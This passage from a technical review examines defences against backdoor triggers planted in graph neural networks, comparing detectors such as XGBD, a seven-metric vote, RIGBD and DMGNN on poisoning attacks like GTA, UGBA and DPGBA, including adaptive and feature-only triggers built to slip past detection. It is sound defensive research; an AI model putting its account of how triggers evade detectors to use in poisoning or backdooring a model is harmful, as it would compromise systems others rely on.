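Jiang and Li tested two network types on AIDS (molecules labelled by activity against HIV), MUTAG (molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations) and the Bitcoin graphs. With triggers a fifth the size of an average graph and 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate on MUTAG fell from 77% to 5%. Clean accuracy on AIDS fell by four percentage points with the same trigger size. Most of the poisoned graphs that escaped detection were sparse. In a sparse graph every edge matters, so the trigger's edges don't stand out, and deleting edges does more harm.

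### Widening the loss gap

Image researchers had noticed that networks learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, so a defender could pick out the examples whose loss falls first. Guan, Du and Liu (2023) tested this on graphs in *XGBD*, with 10% of the training data poisoned. They selected the tenth of the graphs with the lowest loss after one pass through the data, when the gap in loss between poisoned and clean graphs was largest. Only 29% of the selected graphs were poisoned on AIDS and 38% on ENZYMES, a set of proteins in six classes. Both figures are above the 10% expected by chance, but deleting those graphs would remove mostly clean data and leave most of the poisoned graphs in place. Guan and colleagues suggest that the method works less well on graphs because a subgraph is harder to learn than a patch of pixels.

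XGBD widens the gap by computing the loss on explanatory subgraphs instead of whole graphs. In the example above, the losses on the whole graphs are −log 0.98 = 0.02 and −log 0.90 = 0.11, a gap of 0.09. On the subgraphs alone they are 0.04 and 0.51, a gap of 0.47. The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data, with a loss function meant to fit the poisoned graphs well and the clean ones only moderately.
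2. Extract a small explanatory subgraph from each training graph. The default explainer is SubgraphX, which searches for the subgraph with the largest average contribution to the prediction.
3. Add the subgraph's immediate neighbours, in case the explainer missed part of the trigger.
4. Feed the result back into the model, and flag the graph if its loss is at most 0.00001. This requires a probability of at least 99.999% for the recorded label.

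XGBD needs no clean validation graphs, which is its main practical advantage over Jiang and Li's method.

The special loss in step 1 is $(\ell - 0.5)^2$, where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss. Guan and colleagues expect it to keep the ordinary loss of clean graphs near 0.5, where the model gives the label a probability of about 61%, while the loss of poisoned graphs falls towards zero. The formula alone doesn't explain this difference, because it penalises any graph whose loss falls below 0.5. A possible reason is that the gradient that would raise the loss again nearly vanishes once the model is almost certain of a label, so a graph whose loss jumps past 0.5 to near zero stays there.

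Guan and colleagues tested random subgraph triggers, GTA, and an attack that uses an explainer to choose where to place the trigger. The table shows the range of AUC across the three attacks. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned graph as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The learning-speed column is for Anti-backdoor Learning, a method designed for images.

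| Dataset | Learning speed | Jiang and Li's score | XGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.76–0.87 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.88–0.94 |
| AIDS | 0.83–0.84 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.74–0.84 |
| ENZYMES | 0.67–0.84 | 0.54–0.63 | 0.87–0.96 |

XGBD was clearly better on two datasets but no better than the image method on AIDS. Its detection accuracy of 92–98% is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that flagged nothing would score 90%.

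Jiang and Li's score did badly here, but the retest did not follow their method exactly. Jiang and Li used integrated gradients, whereas the retest used GNNExplainer, which Guan and colleagues describe as the original setting. The score was also used to detect poisoned graphs in the training data rather than among incoming graphs.

Explanations accounted for most of XGBD's gain in AUC. When Guan and colleagues added its parts one at a time, explanations raised AUC from 0.81 to 0.92, neighbour expansion to 0.93 and the special loss to 0.94, though the last two gains were smaller than the error bars. SubgraphX took 23 seconds per graph on AIDS, or about 13 hours for all 2,000 graphs if run one after another. PGExplainer, which trains one network to explain every graph, took 0.6 seconds per graph, and its AUC was almost as high.

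### Seven metrics and a vote

An explainer does not always find the trigger. Downer, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Securing GNNs*, show a MUTAG graph in which GNNExplainer kept all six trigger edges, and a graph from the DBLP citation data in which it kept one of six. They concluded that the subgraph is an unreliable clue by itself and collected others from the explanation process:

| Metric | Definition | Expected in poisoned graphs |
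|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | Highest class probability | Higher |
| Explainability score | Fidelity minus infidelity, measured by distance from the recorded label | Higher |
| Connectivity | Edges between explanatory nodes, divided by the number of those nodes | Higher |
| Subgraph degree variance | Variance of the number of edges per node in the subgraph | Higher |
| Graph degree variance | The same for the whole graph | Higher |
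| Elbow | Training step at which the explainer's loss drops most | Earlier |
| Curvature | Share of the loss's total fall completed by the elbow | Higher |

The elbow and curvature metrics assume that a strong trigger is easy to explain, so GNNExplainer's loss should fall quickly. This pattern reverses with very small triggers, so Downer and colleagues first convert each elbow and curvature value to its distance from the clean average, in standard deviations. Graph degree variance does not require an explainer.

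The defender computes all seven metrics on 50 clean graphs and sets each threshold at the 75th percentile, or at the 25th for metrics where low values are suspicious. A training graph gets one vote for each threshold it crosses, and the detector flags it if it has at least $k$ votes. Downer and colleagues recommend starting with $k = 2$. This rule flags graphs easily, since a quarter of clean graphs cross each threshold by design. If the metrics were independent, 56% of clean graphs would get at least two votes and 24% would get at least three. The metrics overlap, so the true rates will differ.

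The tests used six datasets: MUTAG, AIDS, PROTEINS, DBLP and two IMDB datasets of film actors' networks. They covered random triggers; clean-label triggers; Motif-Backdoor, whose triggers resemble naturally occurring structures; TRAP, which tailors its changes to each graph; LIN, which hides a random trigger among the least important nodes; and an adaptive attack. The explainer-guided attack in XGBD's tests comes from the same paper as LIN, but Guan and colleagues put the trigger on the most important nodes.

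The next table gives average results when two votes are required. The last column shows the F1 that flagging every graph would give, estimated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Attack | F1 | Accuracy | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Clean-label | 0.78 | 57% | 0.94 |
| Motif-Backdoor | 0.71 | 70% | 0.74 |
| TRAP | 0.79 | 73% | 0.74 |
| LIN | 0.80 | 77% | 0.67 |
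| Adaptive | 0.72 | 76% | 0.63 |

When the detector required all seven votes, it flagged almost nothing, and its accuracy on clean-label attacks was 13%. Nearly nine in ten of the test graphs must therefore have been poisoned, even though the attacks poisoned only a fifth of the training data. Flagging every graph in such a sample gives an F1 of 0.94, higher than the detector's best average of 0.83. The detector does provide information about random, LIN and adaptive triggers, but these scores give little reason to think it helps with clean-label triggers. Compared with flagging everything, its F1 is slightly lower against Motif-Backdoor and only slightly higher against TRAP. Its precision would also be lower in a real dataset with few poisoned graphs than these tests suggest.

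Downer and colleagues retested the two earlier detectors under the same conditions. Jiang and Li's score averaged an F1 of 0.54 on random triggers and 0.57 on adaptive triggers, while XGBD averaged 0.61 and 0.39. The researchers count 34 wins for the seven metrics in 36 combinations of attack and dataset, but two combinations have no results because Motif-Backdoor barely worked on the IMDB graphs. That leaves 32 wins in 34. They also chose the number of votes afterwards to suit each combination. An F1 score on heavily poisoned data favours lenient detectors, which puts XGBD at a disadvantage because its threshold is strict.

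The adaptive attack trains its triggers to get low weights in GNNExplainer's edge mask. It lowered the detector's F1 modestly, from 0.79 with random triggers to 0.72. However, the attack's objective includes nothing to disguise elbow or curvature, which supplied 44% of the votes when exactly two metrics voted against an adaptive trigger. An attacker who knew the voting rule would presumably target those metrics as well. The backdoor was also fairly weak, with an average attack success rate of 61%. Five of the six datasets have only two classes, and in the Bitcoin experiments described earlier a trigger reached 51% on a model with no backdoor.

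### Clean graphs that depend on one small motif

Some correct labels depend on only a few edges. Ying and colleagues ran GNNExplainer on molecules and found that it picked out two chemical groups known to cause mutations, NO₂ and NH₂. If a model classifies a molecule as mutagenic because of one NO₂ group, removing that group could lower its confidence from 0.98 to 0.20, just as removing a trigger would. Fidelity measures how much the model relies on a pattern, so a high score doesn't show whether the pattern is a trigger or legitimate evidence for the label.

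The good results on MUTAG do not show that the detectors can handle this. Ying and colleagues used a version with 4,337 molecules, while Guan and colleagues used one with 188, as did Downer and colleagues. Guan and colleagues describe the molecules in the smaller set as nitroaromatic compounds, which all contain an NO₂ group, so the presence of that group cannot separate the classes. A better test would count how many clean graphs a detector flags when their labels depend entirely on a planted motif. Ying and colleagues built graphs of this kind for node classification.

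Such errors would affect particular kinds of graphs. Deleting every molecule with a decisive chemical group might barely change average accuracy, but it would remove the best examples of what the model should learn.

### Triggers that are large, repeated or well matched

In XGBD's tests, the size limit on the explanatory subgraph was close to the trigger's size. Triggers had a fifth as many nodes as the average graph, or 3.6 nodes for MUTAG, 3.1 for AIDS and 6.5 for ENZYMES, and the limits were 4, 4 and 6. A real defender would not know the right limit. On MUTAG, XGBD still worked with triggers up to 40% of the graph's size, probably because a larger trigger is also stronger and part of it is enough to activate the backdoor. Scattering the trigger's edges across the graph would be a harder test, since neither a small subgraph nor its neighbours would cover them.

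Fidelity can miss a trigger that appears more than once. If a graph contains two copies and either one keeps the confidence at 0.98, removing one copy leaves the confidence unchanged, so fidelity is close to zero. In *E-SAGE*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem when an attack on an ordinary model attached several subgraphs to one node, and the strongest edges made the others look unimportant. Their defence, which works on node classification, therefore deletes the most important edge if its score is suspiciously high, explains the prediction again, and repeats. It stops after cutting a quarter of the target node's edges, or one edge if the node has few. The defence also lowered the success rate of a modified UGBA with two or three triggers per node.

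E-SAGE offers some evidence that explanations can expose triggers whose features match their surroundings. The UGBA attack makes its trigger nodes similar to the target, and on Pubmed it succeeded 93% of the time both with no defence and after the Prune defence. E-SAGE reduced that to 6% by detecting the trigger's excessive influence on the prediction. On Cora, where most nodes have few edges, E-SAGE lowered a clean model's accuracy from 82.9% to 77.7%.

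The same reasoning should apply to in-distribution triggers such as DPGBA's, because an explanation score doesn't depend on whether features are unusual. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* found that DPGBA's triggers have unusual influence, which supports this. But none of the three graph-level detectors was tested against an attack that matches its features to the whole dataset. Motif-Backdoor, which matches natural structures, comes closest, and the seven metrics had their lowest F1 against it. Its triggers had only three or four nodes, so their small size may explain the low F1 as much as their resemblance to natural structures.

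Clean-label triggers are hard to detect for a different reason. The poisoned graph belongs to the target class, so the model has evidence for the label besides the trigger. If removing the trigger lowers the model's confidence only from 0.98 to 0.90, fidelity is 0.08, less than for the clean graph in the first table. A search for suspicious edges would also miss the feature-based triggers that *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* describes.

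### Misleading the explainer

Explainers are also easy to disturb. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, changed two targeted edges in a graph without touching the edges in the original explanation or altering the prediction. On the MUTAG dataset, this replaced 65% of GNNExplainer's explanatory edges and 70% of those chosen by GSAT, another explainer. Two random changes replaced 35% of GNNExplainer's edges on the same dataset, so some of the damage comes from the explainer's ordinary instability. The targeted changes also misled explainers of other types.

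These experiments did not involve backdoors. If an attacker steered the explanation away from a trigger, the defence would probably miss the poisoned graph. Removing the wrong subgraph would hardly affect the prediction, so fidelity would be low and the graph would look clean.

The same team responded with XGNNCert, a more robust explainer based on voting (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025, *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*). It splits the graph's edges into, say, 70 groups, builds a subgraph from each, and adds a fixed selection of other possible edges to each subgraph. An explainer runs on each subgraph and votes for the edges it finds important. Changing one edge of the original graph affects only one subgraph, so it can take at most one vote from a true explanatory edge and give one to its strongest rival. If the true edge leads that rival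 by 13 votes, it will still be ahead after any six changes.

On synthetic graphs with a five-edge motif, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two of the five edges would stay in the explanation after an average of 6.2 arbitrary changes. It did much better than this guarantee against the two-edge attack, which changed at most 7% of the explanatory edges across five datasets, compared with 48–84% for an earlier defence. The drawback is that XGNNCert runs the explainer 70 times per graph.

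XGNNCert guarantees that a graph's explanation will stay close to what it was before someone edited the graph. But a trainer looking at a poisoned graph has only the edited version, with the trigger already in it, and a stable explanation of that graph is useful only if it contains the trigger. XGNNCert also doesn't make GNNExplainer, which the seven metrics depend on, more reliable. Li and colleagues left GNNExplainer out of their tests because its explanations differ significantly between runs. Averaging each metric over several runs might reduce that noise, but it would not help detect a trigger designed to stay hidden.

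Comparing explanations across graphs might help more. GNNExplainer fits each graph's mask separately, so its explanations may lack a global view, as *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) points out. A fixed trigger recurs in every poisoned graph, so a pattern that recurs in explanations for one class is better evidence of poisoning than a high score in one graph. Ying and colleagues proposed aligning explanations within a class to find a shared prototype, and GCleaner, a purification method, uses explanations to recover the trigger itself. Recurrence alone would not be a reliable test, because NO₂ groups also recur and attacks such as GTA and TRAP give each graph its own trigger.

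## Removing edges and watching the prediction change

GNNExplainer and similar methods estimate which edges a prediction depends on, and a bad estimate can hide a trigger. A defender can instead remove edges and see whether the prediction changes. This test should work whatever the trigger's features look like. DPGBA's trigger nodes resemble ordinary ones, but they still have to change the attacked node's prediction to the attacker's chosen class, so removing the edges that connect them to that node should change the prediction back.

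Two defences for node classification, RIGBD and DMGNN, use this idea. RIGBD removes edges at random, while DMGNN trains a generative model to suggest which part of the graph to remove.

### Dropping edges at random

Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who presented RIGBD at the ICLR conference in 2025, observed that a poisoned node's prediction changes much more when it loses a trigger edge than a clean node's does when it loses an ordinary edge. But testing every edge separately would be slow, because OGB-arxiv has 1,166,243 edges and each would need its own run of the model. It could also miss a trigger attached by two edges, since either one might keep the backdoor active. RIGBD therefore drops many edges at once:

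1. Train a model on the poisoned graph, backdoor included, and record every node's class probabilities.
2. Delete each edge with probability $\beta$ and run the same model on what is left.
3. Repeat step 2 $K$ times, starting from the full graph each time, and add up how far each node's probabilities move.
4. Flag the labelled nodes with the highest totals, and take the label they share as the target class.
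5. Train the final model with a loss that lowers its confidence in the target class for the flagged nodes.

The total in step 3 is the node's variance score:

$$s(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} D\big(p(v),\, p_k(v)\big)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the vector of class probabilities on the full graph, $p_k(v)$ is the vector from run $k$, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. Suppose $D$ is the drop in the predicted class's probability, with $\beta$ = 0.5 and $K$ = 20. A poisoned node has one trigger edge, and the probability of its predicted class falls from 0.98 to 0.10 whenever that edge is missing. This happens in about ten runs, so the node scores about 8.8. A clean node with many neighbours might lose 0.05 in every run and score 1.0.

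If a trigger has $m$ edges to its target, a single run drops them all with probability $\beta^m$. The chance that this happens at least once in $K$ runs is $1 - (1 - \beta^m)^K$. With the same settings as above:

| Trigger edges | All dropped in a given run | All dropped at least once in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.9999% |
| 2 | 25% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 93.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 47.0% |

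Twenty runs are therefore enough for one or two trigger edges. For five edges, 100 runs would raise the chance of removing all five at least once from 47% to 96%, but the poisoned node still would not stand out, because the score is a sum over all runs. If one surviving edge keeps the backdoor fully active, the prediction changes only when all five are missing, which happens in one run out of 32 on average. Over 20 runs, the poisoned node would score about 0.55 on average, less than the clean node's 1.0, and more runs raise both scores in proportion. A defender could use the largest change in any run instead of the total, although that would also flag clean nodes whose prediction changed sharply in a single run.

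### Why clean nodes should stay put

Randomly dropping edges also disturbs clean nodes, especially those with few edges. At a drop rate of 0.5, a clean node with four edges, the average in Cora, has a 72% chance of losing all four at least once in 20 runs. A node with one edge loses it in about half the runs.

Most graph convolutions treat each node as its own neighbour. The convolution that Zhang, Lin and colleagues analyse leaves out this self-connection, so a node's new vector depends only on the nodes around it. This makes it harder for the model to memorise a poisoned node's false label from the node's own features. If the model did memorise it, removing the trigger would not change the prediction. In a two-layer network, those features can still come back through a neighbour. But a clean node that loses all its neighbours has no input, and its prediction can change as much as a poisoned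 node's.

Theorem 1 in their paper covers clean nodes that keep enough neighbours. It assumes that a node's neighbours are drawn independently from a distribution that depends on the node's class, and that feature values are bounded. Dropping edges at random then leaves the expected average of the neighbours' features unchanged, and the actual average is likely to be close to it. Trigger nodes break this pattern because they do not come from that distribution, or at least affect the model much more than ordinary neighbours do.

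Guarantees of this kind are weak for small neighbourhoods. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $m$ independent numbers between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by at least $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2mt^2}$. For $t$ = 0.3 and 50 surviving neighbours, this bound is 0.02%. For two surviving neighbours, which is typical of Cora after half the edges are removed, the bound is 1.4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Independence is also doubtful in a citation graph, because authors choose references that go together.

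### Training against the trigger

RIGBD could simply delete the flagged nodes, but any poisoned nodes it had missed would go on teaching the backdoor. It uses the flagged nodes as counterexamples instead. If $V_s$ is the set of flagged nodes, $y_t$ the target class and $f_c(v)$ the model's probability for class $c$, the final model minimises

$$\sum_{v \notin V_s} -\log f_{y_v}(v) \;+\; \sum_{v \in V_s} \log f_{y_t}(v)$$

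where both sums run over labelled nodes. The first sum is ordinary training. The second has the opposite sign, so it rewards the model for giving flagged nodes a low probability of being in the target class. Suppose there are 100 poisoned nodes with similar triggers and the detector finds 60. After deletion, 40 examples would still link the trigger to the target class and none would contradict them. With the second sum, 60 examples do.

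A retest in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* gives some support for this. RIGBD identified only 10% of UGBA's triggers on Cora, yet the attack success rate fell from 100% to 3.1%.

False alarms do more harm with this loss. The logarithm has no lower limit, and reducing a probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss as much as reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01. Training therefore keeps pushing a flagged node away from the target class long after the prediction has changed. If many flagged nodes are clean members of that class, the model gets contradictory training signals about them. This may partly explain why clean accuracy collapsed in several cases in the same retest, including one on Cora where fewer than 2% of the flagged nodes were poisoned.

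In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' own experiments, RIGBD brought the success rates of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA close to zero and largely preserved clean accuracy. The DPGBA result is the most important, because Prune and outlier detection had both left that attack's success rate above 90% on Cora. With RIGBD, DPGBA succeeded less often than it does on a model with no backdoor, because training with RIGBD's loss makes the model discount the triggers themselves.

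### Searching for the smallest change

DMGNN, Sui and colleagues' method, looks for counterfactual explanations, which are the smallest changes to the graph that change a prediction. Of the five counterfactual explainers that *ATEX-CF* (2026) compares with its own, three only delete edges and two can also add them.

Removing the few edges that form the trigger should move a poisoned node's prediction out of the target class. But removing edges can usually change a clean node's prediction too, so a counterfactual explanation alone is not evidence of poisoning. DMGNN therefore has to find explanations that behave like triggers and then choose among them.

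It generates candidates with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. The noising stage randomly flips entries of the adjacency matrix, which adds some edges and removes others. If each level of noise flips an entry with probability 0.1, the probability that the entry differs from the original is 0.18 after two levels and 0.45 after ten, approaching 0.5, at which none of the original structure would be left.

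In the denoising stage, a graph network receives the noisy graph and the original node features, and estimates how likely each possible edge is. DMGNN samples from these estimates to get a sparse graph. Sui and colleagues train the denoiser with two losses. The counterfactual loss, averaged over graphs and noise levels, is

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\log\big(1 - f_{\hat y}(\bar{G})\big)$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the denoised graph and $\hat y$ is the label of the original one. If the classifier still gives that label a probability of 0.98, the loss is 3.91. If the probability has fallen to 0.10, the loss is 0.11. The denoiser is therefore rewarded for graphs that change the prediction.

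A denoiser trained only on this loss could wreck the graph, since that also changes predictions. The distribution loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ penalises it for failing to recover the original graph. Each noise level $n$ has the weight

$$1 - 2\bar\beta_n + \frac{1}{N}$$

where $\bar\beta_n$ is the probability that an entry has been flipped by level $n$, and $N$ is the number of levels. With 50 levels, the weight is 0.92 when 5% of entries have flipped and 0.12 when 45% have, so recovering a lightly damaged graph counts for more. The full loss is $\lambda\mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_d$, and Sui and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1. The distribution loss keeps the explanations close to real data, which is meant to help DMGNN find in-distribution triggers. On its own, though, it would teach the denoiser to rebuild the poisoned graph with the trigger still in it.

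### Finding the target class and pruning

The defender doesn't know the target class, so DMGNN tries each class. It takes an explanation found for one class and adds it to nodes from other classes. If the class is the target, the explanation should contain the trigger and consistently change those nodes' predictions to that class. For any other class, Sui and colleagues expect the explanation to change predictions less reliably, because the nodes' own features also affect the prediction.

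This expectation may fail for a class whose typical neighbours can change a node's prediction to that class without any backdoor, as DPGBA's triggers did on a clean model. Comparing classes should still reveal the real target if the backdoor is much stronger than any natural pattern. Sui and colleagues do not report how often DMGNN identifies the right class.

Once it has a target class $T$, DMGNN turns to reverse sampling pruning:

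1. Start from a random graph in which each possible edge is present with probability one half.
2. Denoise the graph step by step, favouring versions that the classifier assigns to $T$.
3. Keep the resulting explanations once the classifier's confidence in $T$ reaches a threshold $p$, set to 0.9.
4. For each poisoned node, remove the explanation whose removal gives the highest confidence in some class other than $T$.

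For step 4, suppose three candidate subgraphs all support the target class with at least 0.9 confidence. Removing the first gives the node's most likely class other than the target a probability of 0.85, removing the second gives 0.55, and removing the third gives 0.30. DMGNN removes the first. The other two may have missed part of the trigger or included legitimate edges that the node needs for its correct label. The defender does not know the correct label, so high confidence is only a proxy for having restored it.

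### DMGNN's results

Sui and colleagues tested GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on four datasets, using a two-layer GIN, a graph network that adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours. They poisoned 3% of the training set. The table gives the attack success rate and then the clean accuracy under DPGBA, in per cent.

| Dataset | No defence | Prune | RIGBD | DMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 95.6 / 82.7 | 90.2 / 80.2 | 12.3 / 79.9 | 1.4 / 81.1 |
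| Pubmed | 89.9 / 85.3 | 89.4 / 80.7 | 11.8 / 78.5 | 2.1 / 81.9 |
| Flickr | 92.2 / 45.6 | 87.2 / 40.5 | 12.8 / 40.8 | 2.5 / 43.8 |
| OGB-arxiv | 94.9 / 67.7 | 88.9 / 60.3 | 11.4 / 60.3 | 1.3 / 64.9 |

DMGNN reduced the attack success rates of GTA and UGBA to between 0.5% and 1.7%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percentage points across all three attacks. On Cora, DMGNN also kept every attack's success rate below 3% when Sui and colleagues varied the share of poisoned training data from 1% to 9%, and it worked on two other network types, GCN and GAT.

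The counterfactual loss and reverse sampling both seem necessary. When Sui and colleagues removed the counterfactual loss, DPGBA's success rate on OGB-arxiv was 71.8%. Without reverse sampling, the success rate still fell considerably, but clean accuracy on Pubmed was more than 20% lower than with the full method, presumably because the candidates included many legitimate edges. Values of $\lambda$ below 0.1 left more of the backdoor in place, while 0.5 reduced accuracy on Cora by 2% and required a great deal of computation.

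Some of the attack success rates are surprisingly low. DMGNN's is 2.1% on Pubmed, where the model's accuracy is 81.9%. If a model with that accuracy divided its mistakes evenly between the wrong classes, it would put about 9% of nodes from other classes in the target class even without triggers. The mistakes may rarely fall in that class, or, as with outlier detection, the evaluation may have counted every pruned trigger as a failed attack.

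Sui and colleagues describe the pruning only for poisoned data in general, so it is also unclear whether DMGNN prunes triggers from the test nodes. It probably does, because if it cleaned only the training data, triggers attached to test nodes would still act as false evidence, and the attack success rate on Cora should be closer to the 34.72% that DPGBA reached on a clean model than to 1.4%.

### One team's test of its rival

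Sui and colleagues report noticeably worse results for RIGBD than its designers, Zhang, Lin and colleagues, did. Against DPGBA, Sui and colleagues measured attack success rates of 11–13%, whereas the designers found rates close to zero. The gap in clean accuracy matters more in practice. In the table above, RIGBD lowers clean accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on Cora, 6.8 on Pubmed and 7.4 on OGB-arxiv.

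The set-ups differed in ways that could disadvantage RIGBD. Sui and colleagues poisoned 3% of the training set, or about 65 nodes on Cora, while Zhang and Dai poisoned ten. Sui and colleagues also deliberately put different numbers of triggers in different classes. They argue that RIGBD does not restore the original labels of poisoned nodes, so accuracy will fall in a class that supplies many of them. This is plausible, but they did not run an evenly poisoned test for comparison or report accuracy for each class.

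The choice of network may matter too. RIGBD's theory relies on averaging neighbours' values, but a GIN sums them. If a clean node has ten neighbours, each with a value of 1, dropping five leaves the average at 1 but cuts the sum from 10 to 5. Predictions for clean nodes could therefore change sharply when edges are dropped at random, making these nodes harder to tell apart from poisoned ones. If Sui and colleagues ran RIGBD on the same GIN, as their set-up suggests, they tested its detector under unfavourable conditions.

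A difference of 11 percentage points in success rate also means less than it seems to. On Cora, 12.3% is well below the triggers' success rate on Zhang, Lin and colleagues' clean model, so RIGBD may have removed the backdoor completely in both tests. On OGB-arxiv, the triggers succeeded only 5.4% of the time on the clean model, so Sui and colleagues' 11.4% could mean that some of the backdoor survived.

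In *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare both methods with a detector of their own. Their results give the same ranking but add no new evidence for it, because their figures for RIGBD and DMGNN match those of Sui and colleagues digit for digit. They also write that neither defence can handle clean-label attacks, but they leave the corresponding cells of their results empty. The claim is reasonable in principle, since a node that belongs to the target class may keep its prediction without the trigger.

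### Leaving the target class and getting the right label back

A low attack success rate means that few triggered nodes are still assigned to the target class. With only two classes, the rest must be classified correctly, but with forty, a defence could stop every attack and still misclassify almost every attacked node by assigning it to another wrong class.

*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* measures this with the recovery rate, the share of attacked nodes that get back the prediction they had before the attack. For robust training like RIGBD's, the expected recovery rate is

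$$\frac{1-\rho}{C-1}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\rho$ is the share of attacked nodes that were already in the target class. The reasoning is that training pushes every attacked node out of the target class. The share $\rho$ that belonged there is lost, and the rest spread evenly over the other classes, so one in $C-1$ lands in the right one. If the classes were equally common before the attack, $\rho$ is $1/C$ and the whole expression also equals $1/C$.

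An experiment tested this with a version of RIGBD that was given the exact set of poisoned nodes, so detection errors could not affect the result. Attack success was below 2% in every case. The next table compares the measured recovery rates with the rate predicted if all classes are equally common.

| Dataset | Classes | Predicted | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 14% | 16% | 16% | 25% |
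| Citeseer | 6 | 17% | 21% | 20% | 21% |
| Pubmed | 3 | 33% | 41% | 79% | 33% |
| OGB-arxiv | 40 | 2.5% | 36% | 2% | 49% |

The prediction is good for Cora and Citeseer but far too pessimistic for two of the three attacks on OGB-arxiv. A likely reason is that it assumes nodes spread evenly over the other classes. When training lowers the target class's probability $p_t$ by gradient descent on $\log p_t$, it raises the raw score of each other class $j$ in proportion to that class's current probability $p_j$. If a triggered node has a probability of 0.90 for the target class, 0.06 for its true class and 0.001 for some third class, the true class's raw score rises sixty times as fast as the third class's.

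Recovery should therefore work when some evidence for the true class still affects the model's output. The even spread is more realistic when the trigger outweighs the node's own neighbours, because all triggered nodes then look much the same to the model. The proof also makes that assumption.

A defence that removes the trigger doesn't face this problem, since the node's original neighbours are still there. In the same experiments, Prune restored the labels of 86% of the nodes that GTA had attacked on Cora, compared with 16% for RIGBD with perfect detection. DMGNN also removes triggers, so it should restore labels better than RIGBD. Sui and colleagues give this as a main reason for their design, but they report only attack success and clean accuracy, which don't measure how many labels are restored.

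### What the two methods assume and cost

Both methods assume that a trigger works through the graph's structure. RIGBD cannot remove a trigger written into a node's own features. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* confirms this weakness: RIGBD kept the success rate of subgraph attacks below 15%, but a feature-only attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time. DMGNN probably has the same weakness because it adds noise only to the adjacency matrix, though Sui and colleagues did not test this.

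RIGBD works only if a trigger has few enough edges for random removal to drop them all at once. DMGNN can in principle find a trigger with many edges, because it searches for a whole subgraph at once. However, that subgraph must be a better explanation for the target class than any legitimate one, which could be difficult for a node with many neighbours from that class.

RIGBD is much simpler to run than DMGNN. It trains a model, runs it about 20 times on graphs with some edges removed, and trains once more. The final model classifies new nodes at the normal speed. DMGNN's published algorithm trains a denoiser for each candidate class, up to 40 times for OGB-arxiv, before it samples and compares explanations for individual nodes. If it also has to prune triggers at test time, it repeats much of that sampling for every incoming node.

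Large graphs are also difficult for DMGNN, because its denoiser estimates an edge for every pair of nodes, and OGB-arxiv has about 14.3 billion pairs. Sui and colleagues presumably ran it on the neighbourhood around each node, since a neighbourhood of 50 nodes has only 1,225 pairs. They do not publish running times, so it is hard to say how much longer DMGNN takes to achieve its extra accuracy.

None of the attacks in these comparisons was adaptive. GTA, UGBA and DPGBA all predate RIGBD and DMGNN and were designed to evade other checks or none. *BadGCL* (2026), which studies graph models that learn a series of tasks, includes RIGBD among its defences and trains triggers to avoid dense or unusual connections. It found that these triggers remained more effective under purification and robustness-based detection.

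The odds for random dropping suggest a harder test for RIGBD, in which the trigger acts through several weak connections and no small group of edges decides the prediction. For DMGNN, the equivalent would be a trigger whose removal changes the prediction no more than the removal of ordinary neighbours. Either design would weaken the attack, require extra edges that other detectors might notice, or both. Neither team has measured the size of these effects.

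## Defences for triggers hidden in features or matched to normal data

Two kinds of trigger get past most of the graph defences described so far. A feature-only trigger alters a node's existing features and adds no edges, so RIGBD's random edge dropping has no trigger edges to remove. Triggers like DPGBA's add nodes, but those nodes look typical enough to pass outlier detection. Three newer defences, CoGBD, SimGuard and PRAETORIAN, look for other traces that such triggers may leave.

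### Triggers in a node's own features

SPEAR, a feature-only attack from 2025, picks the features that matter most to predictions and changes a few of them. In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*'s tests, it changed 2% of a node's features or five features, whichever was more. Without a defence, it succeeded on 93–100% of attacked nodes in Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. RIGBD lowered this to 62% on Cora, but the rate stayed at about 90% or higher on the other three. Dropping edges changed the predictions for poisoned nodes no more than those for clean nodes.

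Prune did no better, and SPEAR's success rate rose by two to three points on three of the datasets. Cutting a poisoned node's edges leaves the trigger in place, and may help the attacker by removing neighbours whose features dilute the trigger.

*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, which presents SimGuard, excludes feature-only triggers on the grounds that an attacker on a social network is more likely to create fake accounts than to alter existing ones. That is reasonable for other people's accounts, but a fraudster can always edit their own profile.

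### Comparing a node with its neighbours

CoGBD, the method in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, is meant to handle both feature-only and subgraph triggers. It starts from feature-based homophily, the similarity between a node's features and the average of its neighbours' features. If a node has features (1, 1, 0) and its neighbours average (1, 0.5, 0), the cosine similarity is 0.95. A trigger that raises the node's third feature to 3 lowers the similarity to 0.40.

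On OGB-arxiv, clean nodes had an average similarity of 0.81 and SPEAR's poisoned nodes 0.09. The gap was much smaller on Flickr, where the averages were 0.32 and 0.31, and for UGBA on OGB-arxiv, where clean nodes averaged 0.83 and trigger nodes 0.80.

CoGBD doesn't threshold this similarity directly. It works as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder on the poisoned graph, without labels, to reconstruct each node's features $x_i$ and the combined features of its neighbours $m_i$.
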